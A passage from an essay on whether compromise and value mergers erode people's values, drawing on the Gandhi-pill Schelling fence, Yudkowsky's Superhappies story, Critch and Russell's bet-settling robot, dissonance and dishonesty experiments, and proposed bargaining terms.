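This gives the altered Gandhi a reason of his own to respect the fence. If he believes that a sixth pill will lead to taking all hundred, he faces 95 more pills, which by his own formula score 950 − 9,025 = −8,075. That horrifies him nearly as much as it would the original Gandhi. But he would prefer a new fence at 90 percent, which Alexander notes he is eager to put up. If he thinks that the new fence will hold, he has little reason to respect the old one.

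How reliable the fence must be depends on what happens when it fails. If Gandhi would then take all hundred pills, the result scores 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 by his original values. He should risk that for a gain of 25 only if he is at least 99.7 percent sure that the fence will hold. If he would instead stop at a second fence at ten pills, the result scores 0, so starting cannot leave him worse off by those values.

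Gandhi needs the friend because the limit has to be enforced by someone whose own values have not changed. Parfit's young Russian relied on his wife in the same way. If the Superhappies altered everyone within weeks, the friend would change along with Gandhi and might be glad to see him take the sixth pill. The altered Gandhi must also still mind the penalty. A pill that made him indifferent to his possessions as well as to murder would make the friend's threat useless.

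It is also hard to know where the limit should go. Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* describes a chain of changes to a person's values that ends badly. In the comments, someone imagines showing the chain to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden and what general rule forbids it, and the person can't say. One possible answer in the comments is that the first step was already wrong, because it would be quite a coincidence to get the first few right without knowing what you were doing.

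With Alexander's fence, Gandhi doesn't have to answer the AI's question, because he can stop at five pills without a theory of why six is too many. But an arbitrary limit will also stop some changes for the better. If Britain had fenced off its values in 1750, people there might still approve of slavery. A limit makes more sense for someone who is confident that their present values are good, as Gandhi is about not murdering people, than for someone who expects to find that they were wrong about something.

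### Losing weight by being wrong

A party's values can also lose weight after a single merger, with no new party involved, because the party was mistaken about the facts. Suppose the couple agree that the family will give more time to whichever tradition their children take to. She is 80 percent sure it will be the Sabbath, and he is 80 percent sure it will be Mass. Both think the deal is excellent, but one of them will see their tradition get less time than they expected.

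*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that something like this happens whenever parties with different beliefs make the best agreement they can. Harsanyi's theorem, which gives each party a fixed weight, assumes that the parties agree about the facts. If they don't, fixed weights can keep them from a deal that both would prefer.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the color.

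A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If the weights are equal, it will always cut the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. The best possible agreement requires the robot to multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or nine to one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20.

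A robot that runs a household for years will settle many such bets. Suppose Alice expects 60 percent of all cakes to be red, Bob expects 50 percent, and 60 of the first 100 cakes are red. Bob's estimate was close, but his weight falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. If the pattern continues, it will be about 0.2 percent after 300 cakes. It would fall much more slowly if Bob learned from the cakes he had seen, but he would not get back the weight he had already lost. The robot neglects Bob's values only because he was worse than Alice at predicting cakes, not because anything was wrong with them.

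This result concerns agreements that both parties prefer when they make them, and Critch doesn't recommend it as a rule for sharing power. In an interview with Filan (2020), he says it could lead to many bad outcomes. The less accurate party's weight "goes down and down and down", and people could all be excited to join an arrangement that later harms some of them badly. He sees a conflict between cooperation and fairness, because letting people bet on their beliefs makes them more willing to join but leaves those who were misinformed worse off.

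Filan suggested that people already live with institutions that reward those who know more, such as the stock market. Critch agreed that the market does some good but pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that not everyone accepts it. They also discussed how an investor who knows little about companies can buy a fund that holds the whole market. Bob could similarly protect himself by adopting Alice's forecasts. Once the owners agree about the facts, their weights stop changing. For this reason, Critch would like people who share control of a powerful system to exchange information.

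Parties risk more by merging their values than by sharing a robot. Critch and Russell note that their plan depends on the parties remaining willing to honor the contract after the robot has settled the bets. Bob, whose weight has fallen to 0.2 percent, might well want to cancel the contract, but if he and Alice had merged into one mind, there would be no separate Bob to object.

The merged mind might not notice that anything unfair had happened. Critch observes that shifting weight toward the better predictor looks mathematically like learning from evidence. He suggests that the shift might feel to such an agent like "finding an answer" to a moral question. The agent would have gradually stopped caring about what Bob valued and might sincerely believe it had discovered that those things were unimportant, even though a correct prediction about the color of a cake is no evidence of that.

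### When everyone ends up the same

Dilution affects values that only one party holds more than values they all share. Suppose each of eleven parties has one unit of resources and gives half of its weight to something they all care about, such as the happiness of children, and the other half to something only it cares about. If they merge with equal weights, children's happiness still has half the weight, but each party's special concern has only 1/22. Each special concern still gets half a unit of resources, since 1/22 of eleven units is half a unit, but the parties now all have the same values instead of eleven different sets.

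Whether that is a loss depends partly on what the special concerns were. A galaxy of ten peaceful species does not become better by gaining an eleventh that eats its children, so more variety isn't always better. Each mind also has more variety in it, in one sense, because it now cares about twelve things instead of two.

Still, the arithmetic leaves out some losses. In the eleven families that keep the Sabbath every eleventh week, a child who wants a fully observant life has no neighbors to learn it from. People who wonder what such a life is like, or whether they were wrong to give it up, can no longer find out by visiting a family that lives it. People also lose the chance to make bargains that depend on a difference in values, like the one between Ord's vegetarian and her friend.

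Separate societies are also unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose each of eleven societies has an independent 10 percent chance of adopting values that ruin it. On average about one will be ruined, but the chance that all of them will be is one in 100 billion. If they merge and their combined wisdom cuts the risk to 2 percent, the average number ruined falls to 0.22, but the chance that all are ruined at once rises to one in fifty. Someone who wants to minimize the average harm should therefore favor the merger, unless avoiding the loss of everything matters more to them.

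In response to this second concern, one reader of Yudkowsky's story suggested blowing up Earth's own sun. This would cut many human worlds off from one another, which the reader thought would raise the odds that some branch of humanity survived. Another reader wanted members of all three species to be free to choose any combination of traits, including being a Superhappy who feels pain and eats babies. That would preserve more variety than a single settlement for everyone, though the Superhappies would still have to tolerate the suffering of anyone who chose pain.

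Critch told Filan he hoped the future would not settle permanently into an arrangement that gave a great many value systems no say. This worry is more about exclusion than sameness. A merger that gave every party its fair weight would satisfy him on that point, even though it would leave everyone with identical values.

### The price of refusing every deal

A party that never compromises keeps its values unchanged, but its share of the world can still shrink. Suppose one party refuses to merge while the other eleven do so with the 5 percent gains described earlier. The eleven end up with 14.8 units between them and the holdout still has one, about 6 percent of the total. If the holdout had instead been the first to join, more than one unit would have been devoted to its values, but nobody would have cared only about those values.

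The holdout may also have to fight. In the passage that LessWrong quotes, Alexander lists the risks and burdens of war between two powerful AIs. Either might be wiped out, and both would have to spend resources on weapons. The winner might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party, and the loser might do terrible damage out of spite or desperation. He adds that a merged agent would present a united front to outsiders, which makes it more dangerous to anyone who stays out.

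In Yudkowsky's "True Ending", humanity refuses one deal, and most of the fifteen billion people on Huygens die. If Akon is right that almost every species humanity meets will be just as hard to live with, humanity could lose another world each time it refuses. Trade would often be a better alternative, though it would not satisfy a species like the Superhappies, who cannot tolerate human pain.

Small parties have a further reason to think about policy, because one deal can make the next harder to refuse. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1 percent of the population, and a 49 percent bloc of atheists who hate religion. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they don't object when the government bans Taoism. They also let it ban Sikhism and Jainism. The remaining religions now have 48 percent of the population against the atheists' 49, so nobody can stop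 the government from banning Zoroastrianism too. The Zoroastrians would have done better to defend every religion from the start, even though each ban looked harmless to them. Similarly, a species that lets its neighbors merge with the Superhappies one at a time may have no allies left when its turn comes.

The same kind of reasoning can favor compromise. Suppose a civilization is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party at its next meeting. If the stronger party always takes 90 percent of what is at stake, the civilization has an even chance of getting 90 percent or 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only as much as getting 30 percent for certain. A policy of always dividing things equally would give it 50 percent. A civilization that considered only the current meeting would see no reason to share equally when it was stronger, but over many meetings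 it would do much better if everyone followed that policy. The humans in the story would have gained from such a rule when they met the Superhappies, but they had not thought of applying it to the Babyeaters.

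## Do people who compromise come to hold different values?

Alexander's story stipulates that the pills change Gandhi's values, but psychologists have never tested whether a real bargain can change a deep value. To do so, they would have to recruit hundreds of couples like the Catholic man and the Jewish woman, tell a random half to make the agreement, and follow everyone for decades. Instead, they have paid students to say things they don't believe and given people repeated chances to cheat, usually for about an hour. None of the experiments below involved a negotiated change of values, so their evidence is indirect.

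Compromise often requires people to act against their own views and to defend the settlement afterwards. A wife who has agreed to relax her religious observance, for example, may have to explain to her mother why four services a year are enough. If people come to believe what they say in such conversations, a compromise over conduct could change their values even though nobody agreed to that.

### A dollar for a lie

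In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts don't fit together, such as "that was dull" and "I told someone it was fun". He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. People can relieve it by deciding that the thing was fun after all.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the amount of dissonance as depending on

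D / (D + C)

where D stands for the thoughts that clash with what the person said and C for the thoughts that fit with it. A good reason for having said it, such as a large payment, adds to C. If D is 3 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.75. If a bigger payment raises C to 9, the ratio drops to 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that people will change their minds more when someone pays them less.

To test this, the two psychologists had 71 male Stanford students do two deliberately boring tasks. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant, a young woman who was in on the experiment, that the tasks were enjoyable. He offered them either $1 or $20 (over $200 today). Afterwards, an interviewer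 who did not know what anyone had been paid asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

Students who had told no lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those who had lied for $20 rated them −0.05, which was not reliably different, and those who had lied for $1 rated them +1.35.

If the same thing happens in a marriage, generous terms would make people's values less likely to change. A husband who gets a lot in return for keeping the Sabbath can tell himself that he does it for what he gets. If he gets very little, he needs another way to explain why he keeps it, and may decide that he values the Sabbath itself.

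But the result comes from only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the 71 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the young woman that the experiment was really boring. People who won't tell the lie are presumably less likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect of the small payment.

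The students also changed their opinion of some pegs and spools, which is a long way from changing what they cared about.

### Thirty-nine laboratories try again

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. The reasoning was similar. Someone who writes an essay against her own opinion can blame the professor if she was told to write it, but not if she volunteered. In a typical 1983 experiment, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to argue for one. With only ten students in each group, they found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times larger than is usual in social psychology.

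Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 students. In most laboratories, the students first gave their opinion on raising tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. About two weeks later, they spent up to five minutes writing arguments. The experimenters told one group to argue for higher fees. They asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they were free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

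The students then gave their opinion on fees again. Both scales in this table run from 1 to 9:

| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse | Support for higher fees beforehand | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees, on instruction | 4.44 | 1.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies | 6.91 | 1.62 | +0.47 |

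The researchers had set out to replicate the reminder's effect on students' opinions. The reminder made students feel freer, as intended, but it made no reliable difference to their opinions. Writing the arguments did make a difference, but the third group also moved by about half a point, so arguing for higher fees accounts for only the other half point or so. After that shift, the students who had argued for higher fees averaged about 2.6 out of 9 and were still firmly against them.

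Dissonance may not have caused the shift. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the third group, as the theory predicts. But among those whom the experimenters had reminded of their freedom, the most uncomfortable students ended up less favorable to higher fees, contrary to the theory. A simpler explanation is that people who spend five minutes looking for good arguments sometimes find one that persuades them. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King that fit this explanation. People who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved further toward it than people who heard the speech or read it aloud from a script.

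If people persuade themselves by looking for arguments, a party that has to keep justifying a bargain may gradually come to agree with it, while one that only keeps its side may be little affected. The wife might be more affected by defending the bargain to her mother in ten conversations than by a year of skipped services. She might also discover a good reason for being less strict, and then she would have changed her mind for a reason of the right kind.

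### What the failed replication leaves standing

Several psychologists defended the older finding, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) replies to them on behalf of the replication team. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones had pointed out that students who were instructed to write rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. Perhaps they felt free enough to experience dissonance too, which would explain why the two groups changed by the same amount. Modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, could have made them feel freer. The team looked at 61 earlier studies that had measured how free people felt. Nine of them reported even higher ratings among people who supposedly had little choice, yet still claimed to find the effect.

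*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linner and Erb, 2024) reanalyzed the replication's data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of assigned group. Students who had argued for higher fees moved toward supporting them only if they reported having felt free. This seems to support the old theory, but nobody assigned those feelings at random. Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opposition to higher fees may both make students feel less free while defending them and make their opinions harder to change.

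The earlier studies are a poor basis for confidence either way because most had fewer than 25 people in each group, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication. The team claims only to have cast doubt on the most popular way of demonstrating dissonance, not to have disproved the theory. The replication varied people's freedom to choose, not their payment, so it did not retest the claim that paying people one dollar changes them more than paying them twenty.

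The half-point shift is more useful than the dispute about its cause for judging whether compromise changes values. The students began about 7.4 points below the top of the scale, so arguing once for higher fees moved them about 7 percent of the way there. If each new essay moved them 7 percent of the remaining distance, ten essays would take them just over halfway, much as repeated mergers dilute a party's weight. But the effect could just as easily wear off within hours. The researchers asked for opinions immediately after a single essay, so they could not tell whether the shift would build up or fade.

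An opinion about tuition fees is not a value in the sense used here, either. A student who opposes higher fees because she cares about poorer classmates may change her mind when she thinks of the scholarships those fees could pay for, but she still cares about the same people.

### Small steps toward dishonesty

Each pill makes Gandhi mind the next one less, so he keeps taking them. The closest evidence about real people comes from research on cheating. UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, illustrates the idea with Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. Madoff said that it starts with taking a few hundred or a few thousand, and that "you get comfortable with that".

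Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, observed people's lies getting larger in a laboratory experiment. Their 55 participants saw pictures of glass jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. In one version of the task, participants gained by exaggerating and the partner lost. In another, both gained. In a third, the partner gained and the participant lost. The researchers also showed participants the same jars when nobody could gain from a lie, so they could estimate how much each person was exaggerating without having to ask.

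Over 60 rounds, participants exaggerated more and more when they stood to gain, whether or not the partner lost. When lying would have cost them money, they hardly lied, so there was nothing to escalate. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which some lies helped only the partner and cost the participant nothing. Participants told these lies from the start, but only the lies that benefited themselves grew reliably over time.

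The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 people from the first experiment, looking at areas associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala. When people lied for their own benefit, the response in these areas weakened as the rounds went on. The more it weakened from one decision to the next, the more the next lie tended to grow. The researchers think this happens because lying feels bad at first and people get used to the feeling.

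People can get used to something and still care about it. Medical students stop feeling faint at the sight of blood, and most of them care about patients as much as before. The experiment doesn't show that participants disapproved of lying any less after 60 jars than after one. They may have still valued honesty but lost the discomfort that had kept them honest. Over many years, that loss could still endanger the value, since people may stop acting on something they no longer feel.

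The results are also hard to apply to compromise, because only lies that benefited the liar grew. A person who gives way in a negotiation usually gives something up for the other side's benefit, which is closer to the lies that did not grow. But she concedes because the bargain as a whole benefits her. Whether she would get used to conceding may depend on whether she is thinking of the other side's benefit or her own at the time.

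### Gradual or sudden?

In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues looked at whether people cheat more when the temptation increases gradually. They ran four studies with three different tasks, and found that people whose reward for cheating rose gradually cheated more than people who met the large reward all at once. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply to what they are doing. A small breach is easy to excuse, and the next one is only slightly worse than what people have already excused.

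Someone who makes excuses still holds the standard she broke, or she would have nothing to excuse. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that researchers could prevent cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the opportunity. If a short prompt was enough, the participants had probably not changed deeply, although the prompt may have worked by frightening them rather than by reminding them of what they valued.

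Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reports on four in which people were more likely to act corruptly when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it gradually. People who privately toss a coin or roll a die many times, and are paid according to the results they report, show no clear tendency to become more or less truthful. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, lying tended to decline over time, but the researchers had not planned to test this and treat it only as a pattern to investigate.

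They suggest that payment may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues paid people for one round chosen at random, while the other researchers counted every successful round toward payment. When every round counts, people might get used to the reward as well as the guilt, so lying would become less rewarding as it bothered them less. Timing may matter too. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses a "cheat-at-the-end effect", in which people cheat more as their chances to do so run out. This effect might account for some of what looks like a gradual increase in cheating in a short experiment.

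So small dishonest steps sometimes lead to larger ones, but researchers can't yet reliably say when. This doesn't establish that each concession makes the next one easier. It is even weaker evidence about compromise, because cheaters break a rule they accept, whereas people who compromise honestly usually don't. If the Jewish wife secretly ate a forbidden meal on Yom Kippur, she would be doing something like what the participants did. When she eats at her in-laws' table because she agreed to, and says so openly, she has much less to deceive herself about.

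### People who refuse to bend

Experiments on persuasion can make people seem easier to change than they are, because the most stubborn ones often drop out. In the replication, 28 of the students remaining after the first exclusions refused to write the essay, and another 362 didn't follow its instructions. Vaidis and colleagues note that earlier researchers usually left such people out, and that those with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change. Their main analysis included these students, and when they excluded them as a check, the change due to arguing for higher fees was almost the same, at 0.55 points instead of 0.53. But few people would die for their views on tuition fees, whereas most of those who care about religious observance or the eating of children might refuse to write such an essay.

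The same problem arises in studying people who have compromised in real life. Suppose that 50 people care about strict observance at 90 on a scale of 100 and another 50 care about it at 50. Ten of the first group and 40 of the second marry outside the faith and agree to be less strict. The 50 who compromised care about observance at an average of (10 × 90 + 40 × 50)/50 = 58, while the 50 who didn't average 82. An outsider might conclude that compromising had lowered people's devotion by 24 points, although nobody had changed and the gap arose because the less devout were more willing to compromise.

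Festinger and Carlsmith criticized an earlier experiment by Herbert Kelman on similar grounds. Kelman offered people different rewards for speaking against their own opinions, and more of them agreed to do so when the reward was larger. The people who spoke for a large reward therefore differed from those who spoke for a small one, so comparing their opinions afterwards could not show how the reward had affected them.

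People may also resist harder when the other side offers more. If money generally hardens people's refusal to give up something sacred, as in the finding that Tomasik mentioned, the Superhappies were unwise to offer art and jokes in return for human sympathy, and might have done better by giving up something they held sacred themselves. People would also seldom put their deepest values into bargains that could weaken them. But refusing a deal shows only that a person holds her values firmly now, not what would happen to them if she accepted, or if poverty or force left her no choice.

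Holding firm once also doesn't seem to make people more likely to give in later. Psychologists have suggested that someone who behaves well may then feel entitled to behave badly, which they call moral licensing. *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* tested this by offering people bribes more than once, and found no sign that turning down one bribe made them more likely to take the next.

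### Changed conduct and changed minds

Outsiders often judge what people value by what they do, which is a poor guide after a compromise. Suppose a green party joins a coalition government and votes for a new airport in return for a carbon tax. Voters may conclude that the party has stopped caring about aircraft noise, even if its members care as much as ever and decided that the tax was worth it. If the party campaigns against the next airport as soon as the coalition breaks up, the voters were wrong about its values. If it has lost interest by then, its members' values may have changed, or those less willing to compromise may have left in disgust.

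Festinger and Carlsmith collected the students' opinions in what looked like a separate survey of psychology experiments, so that nobody would feel obliged to keep up the lie. The students in the replication, by contrast, gave their opinions right after writing their arguments, and some may have wanted to look consistent.

Evidence from outside the laboratory could be more useful. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws on studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. Conscription lasts for months or years and makes people live by rules that many would not have chosen. When the state drafts young men for reasons unrelated to their opinions, researchers can compare those drafted with those spared without worrying that the more warlike ones volunteered. Conscripts haven't bargained over anything, so this comparison would not test compromise, but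 it could show how years of living by someone else's values affect a person's own.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the worry that compromise erodes people's values. People who argue for a position they reject tend to move slightly toward it, at least for a few minutes. People who profit from small dishonest acts sometimes go on to larger ones, perhaps because they stop feeling bad about being dishonest. Someone who compromises often therefore has reason to watch for changes in her values that she did not agree to, especially if she spends a lot of time defending her concessions or has started to hide them.

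The evidence does not support the prediction that a policy of compromise dissolves everyone's values. That would happen only if small shifts lasted, added up and reached people's deepest values, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. The students argued only once, for a policy of higher fees, and still opposed it afterwards.

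## Terms that would answer the objections

Before the wedding, the couple could write protections into their agreement. The wife might offer to relax her observance for five years and then decide again, which gives her a way out if she regrets the change. The husband might promise to keep the Sabbath but refuse to bargain over baptizing the children, which protects one thing he cares about whatever else he concedes. Each term makes the agreement worth less to the other person, who may want something in return.

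Humans could make similar requests of the Superhappies, though from a much weaker position.

### Leaving values out of the bargain

The most cautious request is for a trade in which humans would promise to give every child a drug that prevents pain, while still believing that pain has a place in adult life. Nobody would have to change their values, so the speed of such a change would not be an issue. The trade would also answer the negotiator's argument that children never chose to feel pain. But she would still feel the adults' pain, and she would have to trust human parents to give their children the drug.

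Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, discusses how much people with different values could gain by trading. In one example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Because the majority would gain little from a second galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

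People can also share resources if the same thing satisfies both sides. Those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each side thought this society 90 percent as good as the one it would have built with all the resources, both would do much better than if they split the resources evenly.

The gains shrink when each side always wants more and wants something very specific. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. No single act of worship serves both of them, so either could probably make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. The Jewish wife and her Catholic husband are in much the same position. They have more in common with each other than with an environmentalist, but that doesn't make their religions easier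 to combine.

Separate territories suit people who can't combine what they want, provided that neither side minds what the other does at home. One reader of Yudkowsky's story asked why humans couldn't leave the Babyeaters to their customs and expect the same treatment in return, but the Babyeaters' children would then go on dying. The Superhappies would object similarly about human children, so a separate galaxy would not satisfy them. In the "True Ending" humanity gets its own territory by force, and the Superhappies presumably go on suffering at the thought of people they can no longer reach.

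Threats can spoil any of these arrangements. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, he will probably wish he had never met her. Even rare threats matter if suffering counts for much more than happiness. Suppose people use 99 percent of their resources for good and 1 percent to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counts a hundred times as much as a unit of good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

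Humans have good reason to ask that both sides give up threats, starting with the Superhappies' threat to impose the changes by force. Humans' acceptance would mean much more if they could safely refuse. The Superhappies would have to let human children go on hurting if the talks failed, and humans would have to give up the bargaining power they get from being able to blow up stars. Forethought thinks that very advanced AI might make contracts impossible to break, but it is not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

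### What readers proposed

One reader suggested switching pain off by default but letting anyone switch it back on. This would answer the negotiator's stated objection, because everyone who suffered would have chosen to. If 5 percent of the people on Huygens wanted pain, the Superhappies would have to accept 750 million people in pain. If they refused these terms, the children's lack of choice could not be their only reason for wanting to abolish pain.

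The proposal still falls short of consent, because adults would lose pain without being asked and have to request it back. A fairer version would leave adults as they are unless they asked to change, and let children grow up without pain and decide at eighteen. But someone who has never been hurt would hardly know what they were choosing, and after a few generations perhaps nobody would choose pain. Even so, individual choice protects minorities better than a vote would. Forethought warns that a majority can ban things it cares little about but that a minority values highly. If 60 percent of humans voted to abolish pain for everyone, the other 40 percent would lose it too.

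Another reader pointed out that humans had never asked the Superhappies to change. This reader proposed that humans give up only bodily pain, get relief from the worst anxiety and depression, and receive the shared-thought form of love, while the Superhappies stayed as they were. The Superhappies had offered humor and better art in exchange for human concessions, so humans could decline these and ask to concede less.

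This would suit the Superhappies, who would keep their own way of life, but it might be a bad deal for humans. On the earlier figures, with fifty Superhappies for every human, turning down what they offer in return loses 50 points per human, by human standards, and saves at most 5. The proposal makes sense for someone who cares how humans live but doesn't much care how Superhappies live.

Another counterproposal would have the Superhappies deal with the Babyeaters on humanity's behalf. The original offer asks humans to eat infants solely to compensate the Babyeaters, and the Superhappies could provide that compensation alone. Humans would then avoid the part of the offer that many of them find most repulsive, while the Babyeaters would gain one species that shared their central practice instead of two.

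Humans have a strong case for this change. Some readers saw little point in anyone adopting the Babyeaters' practice as a concession after the Babyeaters had rejected the bargain. But the arrangement might not last. If humans made a second agreement with the Superhappies a century later, they would be bargaining with a species that by then valued infant-eating, and might be asked to compromise on it. Humans would also need a promise that later talks would exclude the subject.

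### Delay and second thoughts

In *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of the part of the story that contains the offer, one commenter was disappointed by how Akon negotiated. The commenter thought Akon should have asked for the shared-thought gift before discussing anything else, because parents who could feel their children's pain would understand the Superhappies' complaint. The commenter also wanted Akon to warn the Superhappies that many people would kill themselves, and to ask them to put humans and Babyeaters into stasis while small groups worked out the terms.

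Another commenter replied that a species fleeing from monsters should not put itself to sleep. The first commenter answered that the Superhappies would win anyway, and that stasis would at least let them make the changes gradually and in the right order. Stasis also removes the usual objection to delay, because nobody suffers while unconscious. A third commenter doubted that the Superhappies would agree to wait without stasis.

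Asking for shared feelings first is risky. Parents who felt their children's pain would have a relevant reason to want less of it, but they might also agree to anything that made it stop. The Superhappies would probably refuse the request anyway because, as the commenter who objected to stasis pointed out, they regard feeling other people's suffering as a flaw to remove. They would want to go straight to a state where nobody suffers.

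Humans might also ask for a right to reverse the change, but it would be of little use if only altered people could exercise it, since they would probably not want to. A better term would make the change temporary unless people renewed it. Suppose the Superhappies removed everyone's pain for a year and then restored it. Each person could then decide whether to give up pain for good, using their old values and their memory of the year without it. Their decision would be better evidence than the approval of people who were still altered.

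The Superhappies would find this term hard to accept, because after a year they would have to restore pain to people who might be begging them not to. Restoring pain might also not fully restore the old values, since a year without pain could change what people thought of it. And a trial would be useless for infant-eating, because nobody could bring the infants back.

### Values that are not for sale

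A party can also refuse to bargain over certain values. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, contrasts a view of politics as economics, where everything has a substitute and people can always compromise, with a view of politics as religion, where some things are holy and people cannot compromise over them without betraying them. Margalit thinks modern politics contains both ideas, which is why people praise compromise and also treat it as a betrayal.

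Calling something holy can be a bargaining tactic. In 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told the Israeli parliament that his country's land was not open to bargaining. Margalit is glad that the gamble worked but thinks the tactic is dangerous, because people who have called something holy can hardly back down and may end up at war. A list of excluded values carries the same risk. The Babyeaters would put eating children at the top of theirs. Humans and the Superhappies would have nothing left to discuss if humans listed keeping pain and the Superhappies listed abolishing it.

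The parties might do better to describe the dispute differently. Margalit suggests that if Jews and Muslims could treat their quarrel over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as a dispute about using the place rather than about sovereignty over it, the hardest part of the compromise would be over. Humans and Superhappies may never agree on whether pain has any value, but they might agree on who should have to feel it. The couple may find it easier to settle what the children do on Saturday mornings than which religion to raise them in.

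People can also accept some change in their values but limit how much. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer method that works this way. Each person gives every value a weight, rates how well each option serves each value, and sets a limit on concessions. The method links people whose values are close enough, moves their values toward one another, and breaks a link if the gap exceeds either person's limit. It can produce several agreements, each for a different group, and can leave a person who won't concede much in a group of one.

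The method makes concessions more costly on the values people care about most. If someone gives a value a weight of w and the group's rating differs from theirs by d, the cost to them is

(d / (1 − w))²

In the paper's example, two friends both rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety. One gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group settles on a rating of 4, the first friend's loss is (1/0.4)² = 6.25 and the second's is (1/0.7)², or about 2.

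Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on the values of 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. They also tried it on survey data from 36 European countries about religion, divorce and same-sex parents, treating each country as one party:

| How far each party would concede | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
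| Least | 45 | 11 |
| Further | 8 | 2 |
| Further still | 3 | 1 |
| Any distance | 1 | Not tested |

When the countries formed two groups, one was mostly Western European and the other was mostly Eastern European but included Italy and Portugal. In both studies, allowing several agreements generally left the parties closer to their own values than a single agreement did. This is unsurprising, since people can stay closer to their own views if they only have to agree with people like themselves. The researchers set the limits based on how far apart the parties' values were, without asking anyone how far they would concede. Nobody's values changed in either study.

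The limits also protect people less than they seem to. The paper defines them by how far an agreement may depart from a person's own values, but at each step the method compares people's current values with one another. Suppose four people start at 0, 9, 18 and 27 on a scale, care equally about the subject, and will each concede up to 10 points. Each is within 10 points of the next, so the method links them all and they settle at the average, 13.5. The two people at the ends have moved 13.5 points, even though their limits were 10.

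A party that makes a series of agreements can avoid this by testing each new deal against the values it started with. Like a Schelling fence, the test works only if someone whose values have not changed applies it. The test also makes the party a less reliable partner, because its members may want a deal that their old values forbid. And it would stop them from correcting mistakes in those values, though they could reduce this problem by treating a failed test as a reason to wait and argue rather than as a veto.

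The next table shows how far each term would answer human objections to the Superhappy offer:

| Term | End state | Consent | Speed | Repetition | Cost to the Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade instead of value change | Answered | Only if refusing is safe | Answered | Mostly answered | Adults still hurt |
| Separate territories | Answered at home | If people can choose where to live | Answered | Answered while the parties stay apart | Pain continues out of reach |
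| Pain off by default, available on request | Answered for pain only | Mostly answered for adults | Partly, since people can go back | Not answered | Volunteers still hurt |
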